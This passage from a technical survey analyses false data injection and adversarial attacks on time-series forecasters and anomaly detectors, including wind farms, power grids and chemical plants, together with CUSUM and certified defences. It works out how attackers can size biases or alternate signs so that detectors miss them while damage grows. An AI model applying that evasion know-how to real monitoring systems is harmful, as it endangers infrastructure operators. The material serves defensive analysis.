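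| 7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

With h = 3, the alarm comes at step 9, the fifth step of the attack. The chi-squared test with a 5% false alarm rate would have flagged nothing, because no residual exceeds 1.96. A real operator would need a higher threshold, since h = 3 produces a false alarm about every 120 steps. To get one false alarm in 10,000 steps, h must be a little over 7. To catch biases in either direction, the operator runs a second CUSUM with the signs reversed.

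### How long detection takes

Let γ be the mean number of steps between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, recount two classical results. No method with the same γ has a shorter worst-case mean delay than CUSUM, provided that the defender knows both distributions. And for large γ, that delay is approximately ln(γ)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one tampered reading supplies. For a constant bias in Gaussian noise, D = δ²/(2σ²), which gives

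delay ≈ 2σ² ln(γ) / δ².

With γ = 10,000, the formula gives a detection delay of about 18 steps for a bias of 1σ and about 1,840 steps, a hundred times as long, for a bias of 0.1σ. The wind farm reports 96 times a day, so those delays are less than five hours and about 19 days.

The formula assumes that the bias stays fixed while γ becomes very large, and it is too pessimistic for small biases. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact expressions for a signal that the monitor observes continuously:

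γ = (2σ²/δ²)·(e^h − h − 1) and delay = (2σ²/δ²)·(e^(−h) + h − 1).

Solving the left-hand equation for h and putting the result into the other gives the following delays for γ = 10,000. The last column shows how long a chi-squared test on single steps would take with the same rate of false alarms:

| Bias | Logarithmic formula | Exact expressions | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 18 | 15 | 520 |
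| 0.1σ | 1,840 | 605 | 9,250 |
| 0.01σ | 184,000 | 5,640 | 9,990 |

For a bias of 0.1σ, the logarithmic formula overestimates the detection delay threefold. For 0.01σ, it predicts a delay of 184,000 steps, which is far too long because a false alarm would normally come well before then. The chi-squared test detects a bias of 0.1σ hardly sooner than it would raise a false alarm with no bias present.

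These delays assume that the operator has guessed the bias correctly. A CUSUM designed for a bias of 1σ needs about 2,800 steps to detect one of 0.1σ, instead of 605. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A CUSUM designed for 0.1σ takes about 42 steps to detect a bias of 1σ, instead of 15. An operator who worries about small changes should design for them and accept a slightly slower response to large ones.

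A monitor that sensitive also reacts to small errors in its own model. If a new turbine or a change of season adds a lasting bias of 0.1σ to the legitimate residuals, a CUSUM designed to detect a bias of that size will raise a false alarm about once a week.

The bias in the residual can also be much smaller than the bias in the readings, because false readings feed into the next prediction. In the smooth series from earlier, each reading is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise. If the attacker adds 0.1 to every reading, the prediction rises by 0.095 and the residual by only 0.005, or 0.016 of its standard deviation. Even a CUSUM designed for this shift would need about 4,300 steps to detect it, or 45 days at the wind farm.

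### What an attacker gains before the alarm

A smaller bias does less harm at each step but lasts longer. In their 2025 paper, Ramtin and colleagues measure the total damage as the bias multiplied by the mean delay. With γ = 10,000, the exact expressions give:

| Bias | Mean delay | Bias × delay | Bias² × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15 | 15σ | 15σ² |
| 0.1σ | 605 | 61σ | 6σ² |
| 0.033σ | 2,330 | 77σ | 2.5σ² |
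| 0.01σ | 5,640 | 56σ | 0.6σ² |

By this measure, the attacker does best with a bias of about a thirtieth of a standard deviation. If the wind farm's residuals have a standard deviation of 4 MW, that is 0.13 MW, which nobody would notice in a single report. Over 24 days, it adds up to an error of about 77 MWh in the farm's reported output. A bias of 1σ would add up to only 15 MWh before the alarm.

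The right measure of damage depends on the kind of harm. Errors in reported energy add up in proportion to the bias, so a small bias that lasts a long time may do the most damage to a bill or a market position. Squared forecast error grows with the square of the bias, so a short, large attack does more damage than a long, small one. The 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues allows for both cases by multiplying the detection delay by any increasing function of the divergence between the legitimate and tampered data.

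Both papers concern an attacker who knows γ and chooses the bias accordingly. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ or faster, the delay grows in proportion to γ, and Ramtin and colleagues call such an attacker covert. The monitor will still eventually raise an alarm, but the alarm is weak evidence of an attack because false alarms come at a similar rate. The maximum total damage, measured as bias times delay, grows in proportion to √γ, so making false alarms four times rarer allows about twice as much damage.

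### Tests for lost randomness

An attacker who knows the model, the noise and the predictor's current estimate can choose the residual the monitor receives, not just add a bias to it. Keeping z below the threshold at every step avoids all alarms, but the sudden absence of false alarms is suspicious. A more careful attacker lets z cross the threshold as often as it would without an attack. Bonczek and Bezzo call this a hidden attack and look for signs of it in the order of the values.

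Their detector computes the difference between consecutive test measures, d(t) = z(t) − z(t−1), and applies two tests:

- The magnitude test counts how often |d| exceeds a threshold.
- The sign test counts how often d changes from positive to negative or back.

The expected rate in the sign test doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. The sign of d switches whenever the middle of three consecutive values of z is the highest or the lowest. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so independent values should produce a switch two-thirds of the time. The detector keeps a running average of each rate and signals an attack if either average moves more than three standard deviations from its expected rate. With an averaging length of 100 steps, rates between about 58% and 76% pass the sign test.

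Bonczek and Bezzo simulated a ground vehicle with sensors for speed and heading that report 100 times a second. After 20,000 steps without an attack, they introduced one that squeezed the test measures into an unnatural distribution while keeping the usual alarm rate. The magnitude test detected it, but the sign test did not. From step 40,000, another attack imposed a pattern on the order of the values, and the sign test detected it. Three other detectors missed both attacks: the chi-squared test, a CUSUM of the test measures, and CUSIGN, which monitors the signs of the residuals.

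The experiment uses one vehicle model and two attacks that Bonczek and Bezzo themselves call primitive. They also derive the conditions under which an attacker could pass both new tests. The CUSUM in the comparison adds up squared residuals, so its failure is weak evidence about how a CUSUM that keeps the residuals' signs would perform.

Neither new test is suited to detecting a small, steady bias. Adding 0.1σ to every residual leaves the values independent, so the sign of d still switches two-thirds of the time. However, the bias raises the share of positive residuals from 50% to 54%. In Gaussian noise, detecting it by counting positive residuals requires about 57% more data than summing the residuals, but counting also works when the operator doesn't know the shape of the noise.

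An attacker can also defeat tests of the residuals' magnitude, sign and order all at once. Chattopadhyay and Mitra discuss an attack that reverses the sign of every residual. Like the mirror-image attack on a linear classifier, this leaves the distribution of independent Gaussian residuals unchanged, but it moves the operator's estimate the wrong way at every step.

Chattopadhyay and Mitra's detector estimates the state of the system from different groups of sensors and looks for large disagreements between the estimates. In simulations with a low false alarm rate, its detection probability was up to 75% higher than that of a rival method, which also required knowing in advance that certain sensors were safe. Chattopadhyay and Mitra assume that only a limited number of sensors are under attack at once. The detector cannot be used on a wind farm with a single meter, because there are no other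 sensors to compare it with.

### Injected values that change over time

The simplest form of CUSUM assumes a constant bias. *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) allows the attacker to change both the injected values and the set of affected meters at every step. It also doesn't assume any rule for how the power grid's true state evolves.

A complete search would consider every possible set of affected meters at each step, which means more than eight million sets for 23 meters. Zhang and Wang's faster method treats each meter separately. It finds the injected value, within preset limits, that best explains the meter's residual, and adds any positive evidence that results to a running total. Computation then grows only in proportion to the number of meters.

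The method was tested in 300 simulation runs on a standard 14-node model of a power grid. In one test the injected values were constant, and in another they rotated among three patterns. In both, the method had a shorter average detection delay than an earlier adaptive CUSUM with the same average time between false alarms. The earlier method assumes that all injected values are small and positive, which was not true in either test.

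The test provides little evidence about small changes, because the largest injected values were about 60 times the standard deviation of the meter noise in the constant case and 97 times in the rotating one. Zhang and Wang's method also does not benefit from knowing the sign of a change. For most residuals, it adds evidence in proportion to the residual's square, so a bias of 0.1σ would make the total grow only about 1% faster. Because the method never subtracts evidence, the total eventually reaches the threshold even without an attack.

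For large, irregular changes, a short memory can work better than a long one. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, simulated a pole balancing on a moving cart. Their test compares the current residual with the average of the latest 20 and flags large differences. The attacker added a fluctuating signal whose random part had about ten times the variance of the sensor noise. The results of three runs were:

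| Detector | Attacked steps flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short-window test | 82–86% | 1.0–2.0% |
| CUSUM | 30–48% | 2.5–2.8% |

The score counts every attacked step, whereas CUSUM is designed to raise the first alarm quickly, so the comparison favours the short-window test. That test would also be almost useless against a steady bias. Once the bias has lasted 20 steps, it is in both the current residual and the average, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Das and colleagues leave small, stealthy attacks to future work.

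### Early warnings from a plant's physics

Azzam and colleagues' system assesses whether an attacker could now cause damage without triggering the chi-squared test, rather than whether the data look tampered with. It estimates the plant's current state, allows for the error that an unnoticed attack could already have caused, and calculates which states the plant could reach over the next 15 minutes. If enough of those states are unsafe, it issues a warning. A low-level warning means that damage could occur within 250 steps of 1.8 seconds each, and a high-level warning means that it could occur within two steps.

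They tested it on the Tennessee–Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In the reactor scenario described above, the attack began at hour 30 and damage occurred at about hour 67. The high-level warning came 19 hours before the damage, at about hour 48. In another scenario, the plant was gradually lowering the reactor's pressure when an attack began at hour 70. The high-level warning came 13 hours before the damage, at about hour 75.

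The warnings came hours ahead because the simulated attacker was much slower than the worst case in the calculation. A plant running close to its limits would also trigger them, so they don't prove that an attack is under way. In the reactor scenario, the low-level warning was on for most of the time before the attack began. Azzam and colleagues suggest using it to collect extra data, and reserving safety measures such as a backup controller for the high-level warning. They argue that ordinary false alarm rates don't suit a system that isn't meant to detect attacks. An operator would still need to know how often the high-level warning appears in normal running, and two scenarios are too few to establish that.

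### Changes that leave no residual

Accumulation works only if the attack changes the residuals. Suppose the wind farm has two groups of turbines, with a meter on each group and another on the total output, and that each meter has a standard error of 0.5 MW. The operator checks that the two groups add up to the total. Raising one group's reading by 2 MW creates a mismatch of 2.3 standard deviations, which the check usually detects. If that group's reading and the total both rise by 20 MW, the sums still agree, so the check doesn't detect the change even though it is ten times as large.

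Zhang and Wang state this in general for a linear model of a power grid. If θ is the unknown state of the grid and H the matrix that converts it into meter readings, any false data a can be split into two parts:

a = Hc + μ.

The part Hc looks exactly like a change c in the state of the grid. Only μ, which no state of the grid could produce, affects the residuals. If μ is zero, adding up a thousand residuals gives no more evidence than looking at one.

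Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which makes consistent changes harder to construct. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) studied whether an attacker could construct them without knowing a particular grid's details. They built the general form of the power equations into a neural network, trained it on past measurements, and used it to generate altered data in simulations of six grids with 14 to 200 nodes.

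They then varied the size of the change thirtyfold. The table shows the share of altered measurements that passed the standard chi-squared check and a detector based on a neural network. The threshold of each detector should let about 95% of legitimate measurements pass:

| Relative size of the change | Passed the chi-squared check | Passed the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
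| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

Even the largest of Xiao and Weng's changes triggered the chi-squared check only 7.6% of the time, compared with about 5% for legitimate data. The check measures only how far the data lie from the set of physically possible readings, and these changes move the data almost entirely within that set, so their direction matters more than their size. The small rise in alarms comes from imperfections in what the network learned, which have more effect as the change grows.

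The smallest change passed more often than legitimate data should, probably because the network leaves out some of the random meter noise, a weakness that Liu, Wu and Liu also found in other artificial grid data. Over many measurements, an operator could look for too few alarms as well as too many. If successive measurements are independent and the normal alarm rate is exactly 5%, then after 1,000 measurements a rate of 3.0% is 2.9 standard deviations below normal, and a rate of 7.6% is 3.8 above. The middle row's rate of 4.9% would be nearly indistinguishable from normal.

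Protecting some of the meters can also help, even if the check stays the same. The share of altered data that passed the check fell sharply when the attacker controlled too few meters, and more gradually when there was less past data to learn from. Xiao and Weng also point out that residual checks on a power grid usually examine one set of measurements at a time. Tracking the grid's state over time might detect a sudden shift, but a slow one could look like a normal change in demand.

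### Gradient attacks that change sign

The attacks in these experiments are steady, slow, random or repeating, and none comes from the gradient of a forecasting model. An FGSM perturbation often changes sign between time steps, and its positive and negative values then cancel in a CUSUM that sums signed residuals.

If the attacker starts at step 5 of the short series above and alternately adds and subtracts 1, the residuals become 1.2, −1.5, 1.9, −1.1 and 1.4. S is then 0.7, 0, 1.4, 0 and 0.9, well below the threshold of 3, although each change is as large as before.

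More generally, what counts is the average change. If 60% of the changes are positive and 40% negative, the average is only 0.2ε. The table shows the mean delay for changes of ±0.1σ in the residuals, with γ = 10,000 and a CUSUM designed for the average bias in each case:

| Share of changes that are positive | Average bias | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1σ | 605 steps |
| 75% | 0.05σ | 1,480 steps |
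| 60% | 0.02σ | 3,640 steps |
| 50% | 0 | about 10,000 steps |

In the last row, the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would. The defender can still accumulate squared residuals, since random changes of ±0.1σ raise the variance of the residuals by 1%. Even the best test would take about 6,500 steps to detect this increase, more than ten times as long as a CUSUM needs to detect a steady bias of 0.1σ.

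A defender who could predict the signs would regain most of the advantage. Multiplying each residual by its predicted sign before summing turns the attack back into a steady bias. If 75% of the predictions are right, the detection delay is 1,480 steps, as in the table. Predicting the signs may be easy when the forecaster is linear, because FGSM's pattern of signs repeats. With a deep network, the defender would have to estimate the gradient from data that the attacker has already altered, and an attacker who knows about the monitor could choose a different direction for the perturbation.

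If the series is smooth, the operator can use an energy test on each window's residuals to detect rough perturbations and a CUSUM to detect steady ones. Both can miss a slow wave that shifts the residuals by at most 0.1σ and reverses direction every 300 steps. The wave is too weak for the energy test, and each reversal cancels the evidence accumulated in the CUSUM, usually before the statistic reaches its threshold.

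## How much harm a small perturbation can do, and guarantees that bound it

A missed perturbation matters only if it makes the model's output worse. In the earlier results, about two-thirds of the attacks that ILID missed still raised the forecast error, so changes too small to detect may still do damage, and an imperfect detector may not be good enough. Detection doesn't always prevent harm either, because the solar plant's forecasts stayed worse than normal even when the detector caught most attacks.

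### Perturbations no larger than sensor noise

Fink and colleagues measured the harm that perturbations of three sizes did to their classifier at CERN. The classifier detects the angle at which a rotating crystal steers stray particles away from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. A false detection can end the search at a poor angle, and a missed detection means repeating the scan.

The attack is PGD, and it combines a change shared by the classifier's two radiation monitors with a smaller one for each monitor alone. The table shows accuracy on 296 test windows, with sizes in standard deviations of each monitor's signal:

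| Largest change per reading | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Fink and colleagues chose the middle size as a cautious upper estimate of the monitors' ordinary fluctuations. An attack of that size reduced accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, yet a check on the size of individual changes couldn't flag it without also flagging noise. Worst-case accuracy may be even lower, because PGD can miss damaging perturbations.

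Adversarial training here means further training on windows that PGD has perturbed. It modestly raises the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 80%, from about 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations (interpolated between the rows).

The errors can also persist across overlapping windows. For one recorded scan, Fink and colleagues computed a single perturbation that changed any given reading by the same amount in every window that included it. The perturbation changed a run of correct detections to the label for a weaker, undesirable alignment.

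### Foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models on eight datasets, including electricity, weather, traffic and sales. Foundation models learn from many kinds of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. One attack, PGD, requires the model's gradient, which isn't available for two of the models because they sort readings into bins. The other, SimBA, only queries the model, trying one small change at a time and keeping those that increase the forecast's error.

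The table gives the range across datasets of the error that each attack added, as a multiple of the model's normal error:

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

These figures are averages over attacks on 25% to 100% of the time steps and over the study's large values of ε, from 0.25 to 1. Ma and colleagues attacked TimesFM on other data, using PGD at a scale of 0.2, and its root mean squared error roughly doubled.

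Damage increased with both ε and the share of steps altered. The readings just before the forecast had the most influence, so an attacker who could alter only a few readings would choose those. Longer inputs also increased the damage. With ε = 0.5 and half of the readings altered, extending the input from 128 to 512 steps raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Under the linear argument, the effect should grow fourfold, since the attacker has four times as many readings to change.

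On the electricity data, PGD raised TimesFM's error from 27% of the average reading to more than seven times the average reading. An error that large would give the attack away, because any operator would reject the forecast. A careful attacker would aim for a plausible forecast instead, which Zhang and colleagues also tested. On average, PGD cut the distance between TimesFM's forecast and an upside-down version of it by 58%, and the distance to a version with an added drift by 80%. Beyond a certain size, larger perturbations brought the forecast no closer to the target and sometimes made it overshoot.

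TimeMoE's low figures under PGD are weak evidence of robustness, because SimBA did more damage to it on all eight datasets despite having less information. PGD failed to find perturbations this harmful, probably because TimeMoE switches between internal subnetworks, which makes its gradients misleading. UniTS resisted both attacks fairly well.

### Attacks that must not raise the alarm rate

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) limits the attacker to changes that don't trigger the detector, instead of fixing ε. The forecaster, Spacetime, updates an internal state with each reading and computes its forecasts from that state. It predicts one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours from the previous 84 hours.

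The attacker follows the gradient and stops just before the detector's score would cross its threshold. One detector is an autoencoder that examines the readings. The other compares the forecasts with the consumption that follows. The forecaster had received adversarial training against each detector's attacks:

| | Autoencoder | Forecast-error check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4–5 a month | 2–3 a year |
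| Typical change per reading | 69 kW | 26 kW |
| Mean absolute error, no attack | 46 kW | 46 kW |
| Mean absolute error, unnoticed attack | 225 kW | 108 kW |

Dividing the published size of the whole attack by √84 gives a typical change of 26 kW, assuming the published size is in the data's original units. That is about 3.5% of the customer's average use of roughly 740 kW. Changes of this size are smaller than the forecaster's ordinary error, but they more than doubled that error without triggering an alarm.

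Anand and Pappas rate the autoencoder as more protective than the forecast-error check, because with the autoencoder the attacker caused less error per unit of change. But the autoencoder let through an attack 2.7 times as large, so the total error was twice as high. It also raised more false alarms. Based on these figures, an operator should prefer the forecast-error check.

That check also limits the harm. It raises an alarm when the root of the summed squared errors over 12 hours exceeds 400 kW, so the mean absolute error under any unnoticed attack can't exceed 400/√12, or 115 kW. The attack reached 108 kW. However, the operator learns of a violation only after the forecast period. The limit assumes that the later readings are genuine. If the attacker shifts each of them by up to ε, the limit rises to 115 kW + ε.

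An attacker can get near this limit without access to the model. If a forecaster is roughly linear, scaling its input scales its forecast by about the same factor. Suppose the wind farm's forecast of 40 MW is roughly accurate and the alarm sounds at an error of 10 MW. Multiplying every reading by 1.24 raises the forecast to 49.6 MW without setting off the alarm. On daily counts of US births, this kind of attack raised the mean absolute error from 379 to 922, while the gradient attack barely changed it. Low harm from one attack is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is safe.

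### A bound from the forecaster's structure

Anand and Pappas also derive a bound that doesn't involve a detector. If the forecaster is linear, its h forecasts are y = Hu, where u holds the ℓ past readings. An attacker whose squared changes add up to at most 1 can move the forecasts by at most σ_max(H), the largest singular value of H. If no reading may change by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most ε²ℓ, so

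‖change in the forecasts‖ ≤ ε·√ℓ·σ_max(H).

To explain what makes σ_max(H) large, they bound it in turn:

‖H‖₁/√h ≤ σ_max(H) ≤ √ℓ·‖H‖₁,

where ‖H‖₁ is the total effect on all the forecasts of the single most influential reading. With 84 readings and 12 forecasts, the upper limit is 32 times the lower one, so the inequality is too loose to give an operator a useful number.

Instability in a forecaster is a design fault to avoid because it amplifies an attack over time. H contains powers of the matrices that update the internal state, so if each step magnifies the state by 5%, a change made 84 steps ago has grown 60-fold. If each step instead shrinks the state by 5%, the forecaster is stable and only about 1% of the change remains.

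### The gap between harmful and detectable sizes

Two perturbation sizes matter to a defender: the smallest ε that does unacceptable harm, and the smallest ε that the detector reliably catches. If the first is smaller than the second, an attacker can choose an ε between them and do unacceptable harm without being reliably detected. The defender can narrow this gap by making the model more robust, which raises the first size, or by improving the detector, which lowers the second.

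The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the wind farm's forecasts normally have a root mean squared error of 8 MW. An attack of size ε moves the forecast by 4ε, unrelated to the ordinary error, so the error becomes √(8² + (4ε)²). The factor of 4 is close to what the figures for the electricity customer imply. The detector runs an energy test on one day of 96 residuals with a standard deviation of 4 MW and a false alarm rate of 5%. The attacker's changes appear in the residuals at full size with unpredictable signs. The two curves are then:

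| ε | Forecast error | Increase | Detection rate | Added squared error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 8.2 MW | 3% | 6% | 4 |
| 1 MW | 8.9 MW | 12% | 12% | 14 |
| 2 MW | 11.3 MW | 41% | 48% | 33 |
| 3 MW | 14.4 MW | 80% | 94% | 9 |
| 4 MW | 17.9 MW | 124% | over 99% | under 1 |

The last column is the added squared error times the miss rate, assuming that a flagged attack does no harm. Of these sizes, the attacker would choose 2 MW, because tiny perturbations add little error and large ones are usually detected.

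Suppose the operator can tolerate 20% more error and wants to catch 90% of harmful attacks. Harm then starts at 1.3 MW, but the detector doesn't reach 90% until 2.8 MW. The operator can narrow the gap from either side:

| Forecaster | Residuals tested | Harmful from | 90% detected from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 day | 1.3 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Half as sensitive | 1 day | 2.7 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Ordinary | 4 days | 1.3 MW | 1.9 MW |
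| Half as sensitive | 4 days | 2.7 MW | 1.9 MW |

Only the last combination closes the gap. Halving the forecaster's sensitivity narrows it more than quadrupling the data does, because the smallest perturbation the energy test can detect shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of readings. Testing four days of data also delays the alarm. An attacker can reopen the gap by choosing a smooth perturbation or reading the window first, either of which can make the detector less effective at every perturbation size.

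### Anomaly detectors as targets

An anomaly detector is usually a model too, and small perturbations can fool it. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* showed this in 2022 on three neural-network detectors, using FGSM and PGD with ε = 0.1 on standardised data. One, MTAD-GAT, had an F1 of 0.999 on data from computer servers. FGSM reduced it to 0.803 and PGD to 0.665. When the attacker had to compute the perturbations on a simpler substitute model, PGD still reduced the F1 to 0.749.

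The paper's abstract gives the lowest performance as 0%, but the lowest F1 in its main results is 0.49. That score is for a detector called MSCRED and appears to be an average over the normal and anomalous classes. A detector that flags nothing, and so finds 0% of the anomalies, scores about 0.49 on that measure. The plots instead show every sample above the alarm threshold, but the detector had become useless in either case.

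The Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using the third detector to monitor a satellite. PGD raised the detector's prediction errors by a factor of up to 42, and the detector flagged everything as anomalous. The institute took the system offline after the researchers reported the weakness.

### Dynamic time warping

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter its decision. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows for small shifts in time.

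Suppose the wind farm reports 10, 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 MW. An attacker moves the peak forward by one report, to give 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 10 MW. Four readings change by 10 MW each, so the ordinary Euclidean distance, the root of the summed squared changes, is 20 MW. DTW first matches each reading with one or more readings in the other series, keeping both in order:

DTW(x, x′) = min over all matchings of √( Σ (x(i) − x′(j))² ),

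where the sum runs over the matched pairs. The peaks match each other here, and so do the readings on either side, so the DTW distance is zero. Liu and colleagues allow matches up to four steps apart.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is never larger than Euclidean distance, because matching each reading with the one at the same time step is always allowed. A guarantee for all series within a given DTW distance therefore also covers all series within the same Euclidean distance, and is harder to obtain.

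### Randomised smoothing

Liu and colleagues start from a guarantee for Euclidean distance, which they obtain by adding noise to the detector's input. This is randomised smoothing, and it works with any anomaly detector that produces a score:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the window and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every reading.
2. Calculate the detector's anomaly score for each copy, if necessary after a denoising step.
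3. Use the median score as the new score, and flag the window if it exceeds the threshold.
4. Find the largest distance r for which the spread of the scores guarantees the same decision.

The guarantee in step 4 holds because the noisy copies of a window overlap with those of a slightly altered version, which is also why small perturbations are hard to detect. Moving a window by a distance r shifts its cloud of noisy copies by r/s standard deviations. Even the best test for that shift has limited power, and the anomaly detector can't separate the two clouds better than that test can. The true median score of any altered window within distance r must therefore lie between the Φ(−r/s) and Φ(r/s) quantiles of the original window's scores.

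With s = 0.5 and r = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the detector accepts a window and the 69th percentile is below the threshold, no change within distance r can cause an alarm. If it flags the window and the 31st percentile is above the threshold, no such change can hide the anomaly. Percentiles computed from 1,000 copies are only estimates, so Liu and colleagues add a margin that makes each bound correct with 99.9% confidence.

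For ε = 0.1, changing all 50 readings of a single-sensor window by ±0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.71. With s = 0.5, the guarantee covers these changes if about 92% of the noisy copies, plus the margin, give the same decision. Randomised smoothing can therefore protect an anomaly detector against perturbations of the size used in most published attacks, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

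### From Euclidean distance to DTW

The last step converts r into a DTW radius e. Liu and colleagues draw an envelope around the series, between its highest and lowest values within four steps of each reading. The amount by which another series leaves this envelope, known as the Keogh lower bound, is never more than its DTW distance from the original. If Δ(t) is the furthest a series can move from the original at step t without leaving the envelope, the total slack is R = √(Σ Δ(t)²).

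If r is no larger than R, the certificate is worthless, because e is zero. Otherwise the published formula, with M the largest Δ(t), is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

This formula appears to be too generous. It assumes that the attacker leaves the envelope at a single reading, but spreading the excess over all the readings produces a smaller lower bound. The argument then supports only

e = r − R.

For 50 readings with a slack of 0.1 each and r = 1, the published formula gives 0.61 and the corrected one 0.29.

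Some reported radii are also larger than the stated settings allow. With 1,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and s = 0.5, r can't exceed about 1.23, and e can't exceed r. But the reported results at those settings include radii above 2.2 on three datasets.

Even without these problems, the method suits only series that vary little. In a window of 50 readings from one sensor, R exceeds 1.23 once the typical slack is above 0.17. A wind farm whose standardised output often varies by more than 0.17 within an hour would get no DTW guarantee at this noise level. It would still get the Euclidean guarantee, which is the relevant one for small changes that don't involve shifts in time.

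### Certified radii and their cost

Liu and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors on eight datasets. At s = 0.5, the share of windows with a DTW radius above zero ranged from 11% to almost 100%, and the mean radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. If an attacker changes every reading by the same amount in a window of 50 readings from one sensor, a radius of 0.351 covers changes of up to 0.05 per reading, and a radius of 0.011 covers changes of up to 0.0016. With more sensors, the same radius covers a smaller change per reading.

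More noise gives larger radii but can damage detection. The table shows results for a detector called COUTA on a single-sensor benchmark series (UCR-1) and on data from computer servers:

| Noise level s | UCR-1: F1 | Mean DTW radius | Servers: F1 | Mean DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.672 | – | 0.675 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 0.023 | 0.504 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 0.624 | 0.083 |
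| 1.0 | 0.919 | 0.309 | 0.673 | 0.121 |
| 2.0 | 0.821 | 0.541 | 0.315 | 0.456 |

Smoothing improved F1 on UCR-1 at every noise level, perhaps because it averages out erratic scores. On the server data, reaching a radius of 0.456 reduced F1 by more than half. At s = 0.5, F1 rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset and fell in the other 11. Smoothing also requires 1,000 runs of the detector for every decision instead of one.

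These F1 scores use point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any part of it. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) warn in *ARTA* that this substantially inflates results, so the scores are a poor guide to how many anomalous readings the detector would find.

### Stable detectors accept small perturbations

A certified anomaly detector gives the same answer for a window and for every altered version within its certified radius, so an attacker can't hide a turbine fault or cause a false alarm with a change that small. But if the detector accepts a legitimate window, it must also accept every perturbed version within the radius, including one that ruins the forecast. An operator who wants to protect the forecast as well needs a second detector or a forecaster that tolerates changes within the radius.

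Hojjati and Armanfard seek stability through training rather than proof. They train an autoencoder together with a second network, which replaces parts of a normal series with the sensor's average in whatever way most increases the anomaly score, while the autoencoder learns to keep that score low. Adding the second network raised average detection quality across ten datasets from 0.23 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1.

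The method's performance also declined more slowly than that of three other detectors as random noise increased. The tests included extreme values in 1% to 20% of the readings and slowly varying noise 30 to 10 dB below the signal. But none used perturbations computed against the detector, so they provide little evidence about its resistance to a gradient attack.

Hojjati and Armanfard do prove a limit on how far such a perturbation can move the score. If no reading changes by more than ε, then

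change in score ≤ L · ε · Σ M(t),

where M(t) is the share of reading t that remains after the replacements, and L is the most that the score can change per unit of total change in the input. The limit is small when the second network has replaced most of the window. In use, however, the autoencoder receives the whole window, so M(t) is 1 everywhere and the limit becomes L·ε·T. It grows with the length of the window, like the effect of FGSM on a linear model. Without a published value of L, an operator can't turn it into a certified perturbation size.
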